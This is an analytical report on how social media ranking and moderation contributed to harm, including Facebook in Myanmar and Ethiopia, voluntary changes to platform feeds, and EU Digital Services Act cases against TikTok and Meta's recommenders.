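Facebook improved its moderation. Facebook (2018) reported that it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, and that it had found 63% of them before anyone complained, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017, just after the worst of the killing. These percentages cover only the posts that Facebook caught. According to an estimate in an internal document from July 2019, the company acted on about 2% of the hate speech on its platform worldwide. If users post 1,000 hateful items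 and the company removes 20, 13 of which its software found, it can report that it found 65% of them itself, although 980 are still up.

### Users, the military and the ranking

Facebook may have contributed to the violence in three ways. It carried hateful posts by ordinary users, it hosted propaganda that the military posted under false names, and its ranking may have spread both further. More reviewers could have limited the posts and the propaganda, but only a change to the ranking would have stopped the software from promoting whatever the reviewers missed.

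Users clearly posted hatred on Facebook. In 2018, months after the company had promised to do better, Stecklow reported more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya and other Muslims. Some of this would have circulated on any service that let people share. The persecution is also older than Facebook. Waves of violence in 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, killed many people and displaced many more.

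In October 2018 the New York Times reported that as many as 700 people had worked on a covert operation by Myanmar's military, which spread propaganda through Facebook pages that seemed to be about pop stars and other entertainment. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Its judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), has a section on the "Facebook military network". According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the judges found that the military had organised a coordinated network that portrayed the Rohingya as a threat, and they considered this when assessing intent.

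That finding concerns the state's intent, not how many people the posts moved to violence. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the judges rejected, by 14 votes to one, a separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Soldiers and police did much of the killing, and an army can kill on orders without Facebook's influence. Facebook could more plausibly have affected the local vigilantes who joined in, or the public's willingness to accept what the army did.

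#### Amnesty International's case against the algorithm

Amnesty International argues that Facebook "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya. In its view, inflammatory posts get the most engagement, so ranking by engagement promoted anti-Rohingya posts and showed them to the people most likely to act on them. By this argument, moderation can never be enough, because reviewers remove individual posts while the ranking keeps promoting similar ones.

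Amnesty International's evidence consists of internal documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 and interviews with ten Rohingya and twelve other people, including activists and former Meta staff. A 2016 document says that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. According to another from August 2019, the company had compelling evidence that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished.

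In Myanmar, Facebook supported a local campaign against hate speech by releasing a pack of stickers that users could post on hateful items. An activist who worked on the campaign said the algorithm treated the stickers as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and showed it to more people. This is plausible because engagement ranking scores a post by a weighted sum of the chances of each kind of response. In a hypothetical example, a hateful post has a 5% chance of a like, weighted 1, and a 2% chance of a comment, weighted 15, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. If the stickers count as comments and raise the chance of a comment to 4%, the score nearly doubles to 0.65.

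This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Amnesty International's claim that there is "little room for doubt". The 2016 warning echoes Monica Lee's study of German groups, and the 2019 document is about Facebook in general. The sticker story is plausible, but it is one participant's account. Measuring amplification in Myanmar would require the exposure logs from 2016 and 2017, which would show how many views of the military's pages came from recommendations and how high those pages ranked. Amnesty International asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred. Meta declined to answer because of pending lawsuits.

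Research on other countries suggests that media can add to violence with or without algorithmic ranking. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station's hate broadcasts in 1994 with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts, which involved no algorithm. In Germany, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that attacks on refugees rose along with anti-refugee posts in places with many Facebook users, and that the link largely disappeared during local internet or Facebook outages. Their study measures the effect of access to Facebook, including its ranking. A similar comparison in Myanmar could use the dates when mobile coverage reached each township, but it could not separate the effect of the ranking from that of the posts.

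### Ethiopia and the split in spending

In November 2020, war broke out between Ethiopia's federal government and forces in the northern region of Tigray. According to 2020 documents that Haugen disclosed, Facebook had no software to detect hate speech in Oromo or Amharic, Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages. It also had none to detect misinformation in Burmese, three years after the attacks on the Rohingya.

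On 3 November 2021, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home in Bahir Dar, Ethiopia. About three weeks earlier, Facebook posts had identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to take the posts down. Facebook did not need statistics to detect this harm, because the posts named Meareg Amare and his son had complained.

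In March 2022 Global Witness, a campaign group, submitted eight Burmese advertisements containing incitement against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved all eight. Global Witness withdrew the advertisements before anyone saw them. That June, Facebook also approved the hateful advertisements Global Witness submitted for Ethiopia. The tests covered advertisements, not ordinary posts, but a company has more reason to check what it is paid to publish.

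Money explains part of the pattern. According to a document Haugen disclosed, which the New York Times described in October 2021, Facebook allotted 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. North America had about 10% of daily users. On those figures, the company spent about 60 times as much per user in the US as elsewhere (87/10 against 13/90). The Wall Street Journal reported that staff and contractors spent 3.2 million hours finding and labelling false information in 2020, 13% of them on countries other than the US. That share is 416,000 hours, or about 200 people working full-time.

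Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said the budget figures were incomplete because they left out outside fact-checkers, most of whom work in other countries. The figures also cover only misinformation, not all safety work. Even if the true ratio were ten to one, people would have the least protection in places where newspapers, courts and police were also least able to help.

### The lawsuits up to 2026

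Rohingya refugees filed claims against Meta in the United States and the United Kingdom in December 2021. In the American case, two women alleged that Facebook's algorithms had contributed to attacks on their villages. Curley (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Finds Section 230 Blocks Meta Genocide Claims* that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims on 28 April 2026. The judges held that their earlier decisions extended Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, to these claims. They did not decide whether Facebook's ranking did any harm. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June, according to Curley (2026) in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

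Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not hear a case about Ethiopia. In April 2025 the High Court allowed the case to proceed because Sama, a contractor, had moderated content for Meta in Nairobi. Mereja Media's *Meta returns to Kenya's High Court on Thursday* reports that in November 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the petitioners could add new evidence. Nearly four years after the filing, the court had still not ruled on the allegations.

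Refugees in Bangladesh had also asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project in their camps. Meta replied in 2021 that it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities". The refugees then filed a complaint under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which are not legally binding.

### Why the warnings changed so little

The harm in Myanmar was extreme and fell on one group, unlike the diffuse harm that feeds may do to teenagers, and local people recognised the danger years ahead. Facebook had evidence of deadly violence after the Mandalay riots of July 2014 but did not ban Min Aung Hlaing until 49 months later. Detection was quick, and most of the delay came afterwards because the people who understood the danger had no power over the company.

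In the United States, a similar failure would have put Facebook under pressure from journalists, senators and advertisers within days. Myanmar's government could block the site, as it did in 2014, but its armed forces were running the covert pages, so the state could not be relied on to protect the Rohingya. The activists who flew to California depended on the goodwill of the officials they met.

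A global hate speech rate like the one Clegg cited in 2021 would not have revealed the problem in Myanmar either. Myanmar's 20 million users made up less than 1% of Facebook's 2.3 billion in 2018. If hate speech made up 0.08% of views elsewhere and ten times that in Myanmar, and everyone viewed the same amount, the worldwide average would rise only from 0.080% to 0.086%. Even that small rise would appear only if someone who read Burmese had labelled a sample of posts. A company with too few speakers of a language can therefore record a low rate of harm in that language because it has measured very little of it.

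Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy* shows that hiring alone did not fix Facebook's moderation in Myanmar. Most reviewers worked in Ireland and Malaysia, and Victoire Rio of the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network said that many of those in Ireland had not lived in Myanmar since the internet became widespread there. She saw more moderation errors in the third quarter of 2018, when Facebook reported progress. In *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026), published shortly before the genocide ruling, the Myanmar Internet Project was still asking for stronger moderation in Burmese and other minority languages.

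The iterative-deployment claim is weakened because a product can look safe in its first markets and fail in a later one because of conditions absent from the first, such as a language its software can't process or an army that runs fake pages. A company that releases a product country by country would need reviewers and a way to receive warnings in each country before it grew there. Facebook launched its free version in Myanmar two years after the Mandalay riots, when it had already heard from Callan, Schissler and Madden.

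## What the platforms changed without being ordered to

Facebook rewrote the formula that ranked posts for all its users before it banned Min Aung Hlaing in August 2018. No court or regulator ordered that change or any of the others listed here. Together, these changes are the main evidence for the view that the platforms corrected themselves.

| Date | Change | Kind | What came just before | What happened later |
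|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Facebook ranks for "meaningful social interactions" | Ranking objective | Falling engagement and public criticism | Facebook weakened it in stages from 2020 |
| January 2019 | YouTube recommends "borderline" videos less | Exposure | A year of critical press | YouTube extended it to more countries |
| November 2020 | Facebook's emergency election measures | Exposure | False claims of voter fraud | Facebook withdrew some within weeks |
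| May 2021 | Instagram lets users hide like counts | Interface | Worry about social comparison | It remained optional |
| September 2024 | Instagram's Teen Accounts | Interface and exposure | Lawsuits by 41 states, a bill in Congress | Meta extended them to Facebook and Messenger |
| January 2025 | Meta stops demoting misinformation in the US | Exposure, reversed | Donald Trump's election victory | No replacement was ready at the time |

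### Facebook's 2018 formula

Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook's 2018 change to its feed would help people interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos, which research suggested was worse for their wellbeing. Ortutay (2018), in *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing*, reported that critics were saying social media left people depressed and isolated. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the documents Frances Haugen had taken. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

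Under the new points system, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or a message 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how well the people involved knew each other. The company had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries to help set the weights, according to a report carried by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. Respondents said that whom they interacted with mattered more than how, so it is odd that a significant comment counted for thirty times as much as a like.

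In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the formula favoured divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone earned 480,000 points, the same as 480,000 likes would have earned.

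Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The fall in comments slowed and daily user numbers mostly improved, but many users told Facebook in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse. In April 2019 company researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Nieman Lab (2021) cites an outside report from 2019 that found articles on abortion, religion and guns doing better under the new formula.

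The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic, so both the party and BuzzFeed had reasons to blame Facebook. Still, parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Together, these complaints are some evidence that people who post for a living adapt to the formula, a response that the 2020 election experiments could not measure.

Facebook's staff saw signs of trouble within about six months, but the company took much longer to act. A data scientist proposed limiting long chains of reshares in April 2019. In spring 2020 Facebook removed part of the boost for posts likely to spread through such chains, but only for civic and health information and in a few countries, including Myanmar. Staff asked to extend the fix. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff"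 with the interactions the formula was meant to increase. Facebook did not say until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook treated every reaction emoji as worth five likes. It therefore promoted posts because they made people angry until September 2020, when it cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and violent content, and were as active as before.

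### YouTube's borderline videos

On 25 January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. According to *Up Next* (Kelleher, 2019), BuzzFeed had published an investigation of YouTube's recommendations a day earlier. YouTube could not have designed this change in a day, so that article can at most have affected the timing. But the press had been accusing YouTube of radicalising viewers for nearly a year.

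Up to nine outside evaluators judge each video in a sample, and YouTube uses their verdicts to train software that finds similar videos. The videos stay on the site, and YouTube may still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that by autumn 2019, the time US viewers spent watching this material through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%.

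That is a large effect within nine months, though nobody outside YouTube could check which videos the company had counted. It also covers only views that came from those recommendations. If they had supplied 40% of the watch time for borderline videos, a 70% cut would have reduced the total by 28%, assuming nobody found the videos another way. YouTube lost little by making the change, because by its own account borderline videos made up less than 1% of what Americans watched.

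YouTube's change is the best evidence for the view that platforms correct themselves. The company acted without a legal order, reported a measured result and extended the change beyond the United States, although it acted after embarrassing press coverage.

### Emergency measures and their withdrawal

After the November 2020 election, Facebook boosted reliable news publishers as an emergency measure by giving more weight to its internal scores for publisher quality. It had reversed the boost by mid-December.

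Haugen told the Senate that Facebook had relaxed its election safeguards to regain growth, then had to restore some of them on 6 January 2021, when rioters attacked the Capitol. Facebook said it had adjusted the measures as the signs of danger changed, and that it was wrong to blame the company for the riot. The rollback shows that Facebook could reduce misinformation within days and regarded doing so as a temporary sacrifice, but it doesn't show that Facebook caused the attack.

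### Hidden likes and Teen Accounts

Instagram began testing hidden like counts in 2019, hoping to reduce the pressure people feel when they compare themselves with others. In May 2021 it gave all users the option to hide the counts, although its test had found no gain in wellbeing. According to the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the leaked documents, staff had told executives that the press and parents would see the launch as a sign that Instagram cared.

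Teen Accounts went much further. From 17 September 2024, according to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024), Instagram applied these settings to teenagers automatically:

- Accounts are private for everyone under 16, and for new users under 18.
- Only people whom a teenager follows or is already connected to can send them messages.
- The strictest filter limits sensitive posts in recommendations.
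- A reminder to leave the app appears after 60 minutes a day, and notifications are silent from 10 pm to 7 am.

Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of these. Instagram still ranked whatever passed the filter by the same objective as before.

Legal pressure most likely prompted Instagram's teen accounts. Platformer's *Instagram makes teen accounts private by default* recounts that forty-one states and the District of Columbia had sued Meta less than a year before the launch, and that the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act in July. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, wrote in *Our statement in response to Meta's announcement to introduce teen accounts* (2024) that the protections came "following our engagement with them". Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, said that the company had been listening to parents. The launch came almost five years after Instagram's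 researchers told colleagues that teenagers blamed the app for anxiety and depression.

Independent tests of the protections have been discouraging. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), researchers set up fake accounts posing as teenagers, parents and hostile strangers, and tried 47 of the safety features Meta had announced. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as advertised. Fairplay, which campaigns for children's online safety, also wrote that Meta had changed its tool for hiding view counts so much that it no longer served its purpose.

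Meta called the study misleading, according to the South China Morning Post's *Many of Instagram's teen-safety tools 'simply are not working', study finds*. The study covered features much older than Teen Accounts, so its score does not reflect the 2024 launch alone, and Fairplay was campaigning for the bill that Meta opposed. But the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* describes a later audit of four platforms in which 51 of 86 child-safety features failed. Neither test measured whether teenagers felt better or slept more. Meta could find out by comparing teenagers who got the new settings early with those who got them later.

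One part of the launch did go as defenders of gradual release would hope. Meta had required teenagers to prove their age if they tried to use an account with an adult's birthday. By March 2025 it had found that this locked out some parents who shared a device with their children, so it dropped the requirement and began testing software to identify teenagers' accounts.

### The reversals of January 2025

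On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the US fact-checking programme it had started after the 2016 election. It also told its ranking teams to stop demoting misinformation in the United States, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Meta's own analyses had found that its software could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%.

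Sanders and Catalanello (2025) reported in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* that Zuckerberg cited the political environment after Trump's victory when explaining the decision. Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, argued that its systems demoted too many posts merely because they were predicted to break the rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that automated moderation had caused many mistakes, but warned Meta not to limit the new freedom to contested political subjects (EFF, 2025).

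Kaplan's argument has some force, because hoaxes are rare. Suppose software checks a million posts, of which 1,000 are hoaxes, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would demote about 10,000 genuine posts to catch at most 1,000 hoaxes. But Meta could have required more certainty before demoting a post, as it said it would for some other kinds of content. Instead it removed the whole protection after an election, without publishing an error rate. Political pressure contributed to that decision, eight years after it had helped to produce the correction in 2016.

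### Why market pressure can be weak

None of these changes clearly came from advertisers, and only the 2018 formula came mainly from a fear of losing users. Nick Clegg argued in 2021 that users and advertisers would discipline a platform that harmed people. That works only if the people harmed can leave or advertisers object on their behalf.

Some of the people harmed are not customers, such as a Rohingya villager without a phone, who had no account to close. Others are customers who stay because everyone else does. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works through experiments with US college students. Its final figures differ slightly from those in the 2023 draft.

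Students stated the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate an app for four weeks. The researchers told them that a computer might later draw a real offer at random, which they would get only if it was at least the amount they had named. Since their answer didn't affect the size of the offer, students who exaggerated would gain nothing and could miss an offer they would have accepted. The researchers then asked how much students would need if the other participating students at their university were also asked to deactivate, and finally asked about a deactivation that covered all of them at once.

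| Average user's answer, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave while others stay | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| To leave when others are also asked to | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
| For all participants to leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

If a campus where nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one to quit is worth −24 − 55 = −$79. So the student keeps using TikTok and looks like a loyal customer in the company's data. The app could get worse by up to $55 a month before the student would gain by quitting alone. A rival app would not help much either, unless the student's friends switched at the same time.

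When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, students still valued them even if everyone would lose access, so the result doesn't come from a general dislike of technology or from the wording. Of the Instagram users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. In an earlier draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out that this gives companies a reason to make being left out more painful, as when Apple shows messages from other phones in green bubbles.

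The dollar figures are rough. The participants were students, a month is short, and those asked about Instagram put the chance that the campus-wide deactivation would really happen at about 45%. Which app looks worse also depends on the measure. By willingness to pay, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off without the app, but when the researchers asked whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. By both measures, though, large numbers of people use a product they wish did not exist.

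Advertisers have a different interest because they are buying attention. Their spending made up nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020. A company may object if its advertisement appears beside a racist post, because customers might notice. It has no such reason to object if a girl sees the advertisement at 2 am while comparing herself with models. The pressure was limited even on hate speech. Facebook's revenue rose by about a fifth in the year of the boycott, since most of its money came from millions of smaller businesses that did not take part.

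### Losses that platforms accepted

Platforms sometimes accept lower engagement. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. Gleit expected Teen Accounts to reduce teenagers' use of Instagram in the short term. Removing the angry reaction from the formula caused no measurable loss of engagement. The independent tests of less divisive rankings found only small changes in time spent, including an increase on X.

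These cases weaken the claim that platforms will never trade engagement for safety. They also suggest that some harmful rankings persist because of inertia or caution, and that better measurement might be enough to fix those. But in 2018 Facebook gave up viewing time to protect comments and daily visits, which it considered more important to its future. Executives were less willing to make fixes that threatened comments or visits. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had trained software to demote posts that users would probably call "bad for the world". In the first test, people saw fewer of these posts but opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a milder version that did not reduce visits.

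## Risk assessments and enforcement under the EU's Digital Services Act

When Facebook settled for the milder version of its "bad for the world" filter in 2020, it didn't have to justify the choice to anyone, but in the EU it now would. The Digital Services Act, which also gives researchers their claim to platform data, requires the largest platforms to look for harm that their design, including their ranking, may cause and to act on what they find. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces these duties. Between February and November 2026, it accused TikTok, Facebook and Instagram of breaching them through how their feeds work. By early December, it had not made a final decision on any of these accusations.

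### What a large platform must do each year

The strictest duties apply to the same services that must share data with researchers. The law professor Steve Peers (2026) puts the threshold at a tenth of the EU's population using a service each month. The first 19 services, listed in the European Commission's *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines* (2023), included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. TikTok had declared 135.9 million users. Each company had four months to start a yearly routine:

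1. **Assess the risks (Article 34).** At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect, the company examines how its service could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors or users' mental wellbeing. It has to consider the part its recommender plays in each.
2. **Reduce them (Article 35).** Its measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. The law's examples include testing and adapting the recommender.
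3. **Pay for an audit (Article 37).** An independent firm checks the company's compliance and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to set out its response to the auditor's recommendations.
4. **Publish (Article 42).** Within three months of receiving the audit, the company releases it along with the risk assessment, and may black out confidential parts. The public saw the first reports in late 2024, more than a year after the first assessments fell due.

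Throughout the year the platform must also offer a non-profiled feed, one that it orders without using the user's personal data (Article 38).

If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and can demand internal documents. It then sends the company preliminary findings, and the company may inspect the file and reply. The case can end with commitments that the Commission makes binding, or with a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, doesn't publish its revenue, but *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that the company hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025. A 6% fine on that amount would be about $11 billion.

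The duties cover foreseeable risks as well as actual damage, so a company can break the law by failing to assess those risks properly, and the Commission does not have to prove that a feed made anyone ill. This standard suits a subject where researchers still dispute cause and effect. In May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese online shop Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu's case was easier than one about a feed, though, because a laboratory can show that a toy is unsafe, and there is no comparable test for a long run of sad videos.

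### What the published reports leave out

Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the dangers in its recommender that the Commission later complained about. In the Commission's view, TikTok then failed to analyse them properly or set up suitable safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it, both indicators of compulsive use.

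TikTok could have taken both from its ordinary logs. The Irish news site The Journal reported that when the Commission presented that finding, its spokesman said TikTok was "by far" the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds used most after midnight. He also said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. Heavy use at night doesn't show harm by itself, but a company that leaves it out of a risk assessment has not examined the risks carefully.

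Auditors sometimes catch such gaps. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe how the shopping site AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its service as "very low", while its auditor found that it had not shown its safeguards against illegal products to be effective enough. But many auditors declined to judge matters that the Commission or a national regulator was already investigating, because the regulators had information that the auditors lacked. KPMG, which audits TikTok, gave no opinion on TikTok's measures to protect minors. Deloitte left seven areas out of its audit of the shopping site Shein, including how the site explained its recommender and let users change it. Enforcement has therefore suspended auditing in the areas where regulators had the most reason for doubt, and will keep doing so until the cases end.

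The reports are also getting harder to compare. In 2026 Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one, 45% shorter than the two had been, and changed how it ranked risks. TikTok also changed its scoring. Scott and Jahangir note that the documents don't address whether the companies are keeping users safe. A useful report on a recommender would give the same measurements each year, such as the share of teenagers whose feed in a typical week consists largely of videos on dieting or sadness, before and after each safeguard was introduced.

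### From a rewards scheme to the "For You" feed

The Commission opened its main case against TikTok on 19 February 2024. According to *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, by the law firm Schjødt, the case covered the "rabbit hole effect" from the start. Two months later the Commission opened a separate case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that had just launched in France and Spain and gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing their risks. It suspended them within days and later promised to withdraw them permanently from the EU. The Commission made that promise binding and closed the case on 5 August 2024.

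| Case | Opened | Outcome so far | Days from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitment, 5 August 2024 | 105 |
| TikTok's addictive design | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary finding, 6 February 2026 | 718 |
| Facebook's and Instagram's addictive design | 16 May 2024 | Preliminary finding, 10 July 2026 | 785 |
| Minors' accounts on TikTok | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary finding, 24 July 2026 | 886 |
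| TikTok's "For You" feed | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary finding, 6 November 2026 | 991 |

The rewards case supports the argument for gradual release better than most of this history. TikTok released the feature in two countries and withdrew it before it could spread. But the pressure to withdraw it came from a regulator, under a rule that TikTok should have assessed the feature before launch. TikTok also lost little, because the feature was only weeks old and the app worked without it.

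The Commission sought far more in its findings on TikTok's design. In February it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, which it said together shift users into "autopilot mode". It considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, and said parental controls took time and skill that parents may not have. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that this was a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform.

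The July finding against Meta covers the same features. Erkul Dayanç (2026) reports in *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act* that the Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default and recommendations that depend less on engagement. Both findings mention the ranking, but most of the changes the Commission wants are to the interface.

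### The finding of 6 November

In November the Commission turned to how the platform ranks videos. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that they knew of no similar action anywhere in the world. According to the officials, "For You" treats watching or liking a video as a sign of interest and shows users more like it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

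The Commission's objection to rabbit holes on TikTok is mainly to repetition, which is closer to a filter bubble than to the rabbit hole researchers looked for on YouTube. The reassuring YouTube audits therefore have little bearing on its case. Its investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as clips of what someone eats in a day. One such clip may be harmless, but officials argue that hundreds in a row are not, particularly for a vulnerable teenager.

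Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are supposed to vary the feed, don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission says the button stops working because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's express wish to see less of something.

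To see how this can happen, suppose the score adds 0.02 for each second the system expects the user to watch and 1 for a like, and subtracts 2 for a tap on "not interested". A girl trying to stop watching dieting videos still tends to watch them to the end.

| Video | Expected seconds watched | P(like) | P("not interested") | Score | Score without watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting | 40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
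| Hiking | 15 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The dieting video ranks higher even though she is ten times as likely to reject it. The Commission suggests disabling viewing time as a signal, which would reverse the order. It also suggests giving more weight to explicit preferences, which would do the same if the penalty for a tap on "not interested" were more than about 5.2 points. Its other suggestions are to make controls easier to find and to test the algorithm regularly.

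These changes to the ranking objective would not remove engagement from it, since a like is also engagement. They would also help least with users who want the harmful material. If the girl in the example were 30% likely to like the dieting video, it would still rank first without watch time, with a score of 0.10 against 0.06. Limiting how many similar videos appear in a row, which is a change to exposure, would help her more. A feed that ignores watch time also has much less data to learn from, and ranking by stated preferences may strengthen echo chambers, as the earlier Twitter study suggested.

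According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The company said they distort how its platform works and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

TikTok may already hold better evidence than either side has published. Martin recounts that Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Bloomberg reported that an internal review found he had been in a control group of about 10% of users who did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One death cannot show what the feed caused, and companies need control groups to learn whether a safeguard works. But TikTok had this comparison more than four years before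 the Commission's finding, and could have used it to measure repetition and, with a short questionnaire, mood.

### Why so few people switch the profiling off

The law already lets users opt out of the personalised feed. TikTok's non-profiled version of "For You" shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide. A Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026).

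The figure should be treated with caution because it comes second-hand from an anonymous official, and *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission's short public notice, does not include it. It could mean the share of users who have the setting on at a given moment, or the share who ever tried it. It would be about 272,000 of the 135.9 million users that TikTok declared in 2023. Even if the true share were ten times as high, 98% of users would still be on the profiled feed.

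Low use of TikTok's alternative feed doesn't necessarily show that people prefer the personalized one. The alternative may be poor, since a feed of whatever is popular ignores a user's interests, and many people may not know it exists. On X, where the newest-first feed is a tab beside the ranked one, about a quarter of the people in the 2023 experiment had already chosen it. They were not typical users, but the contrast suggests that the design of the alternative matters. Platforms can also make a choice hard to keep. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop returning Facebook and Instagram users to the profiled feed after they had opted out.

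If the 0.2% figure is roughly right, Article 38 protects a few determined people and leaves the system unchanged. Creators have no reason to make different videos for so small an audience. A change to the default feed would affect everyone, which is probably why the Commission did not stop at the opt-out.

### How strong is the Commission's position?

DSA enforcement targets the ranking objective more directly than any other correction so far. Even Facebook's 2018 formula only replaced one measure of engagement with another. The Commission can also see internal documents without waiting for a leak. In September 2026 it proposed a KIDS Act, whose age limits are discussed below, that would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said their TikTok investigation had directly inspired the provision. Because the provision prohibits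 only sole reliance on engagement signals, a platform might comply by adding one minor signal of another kind.

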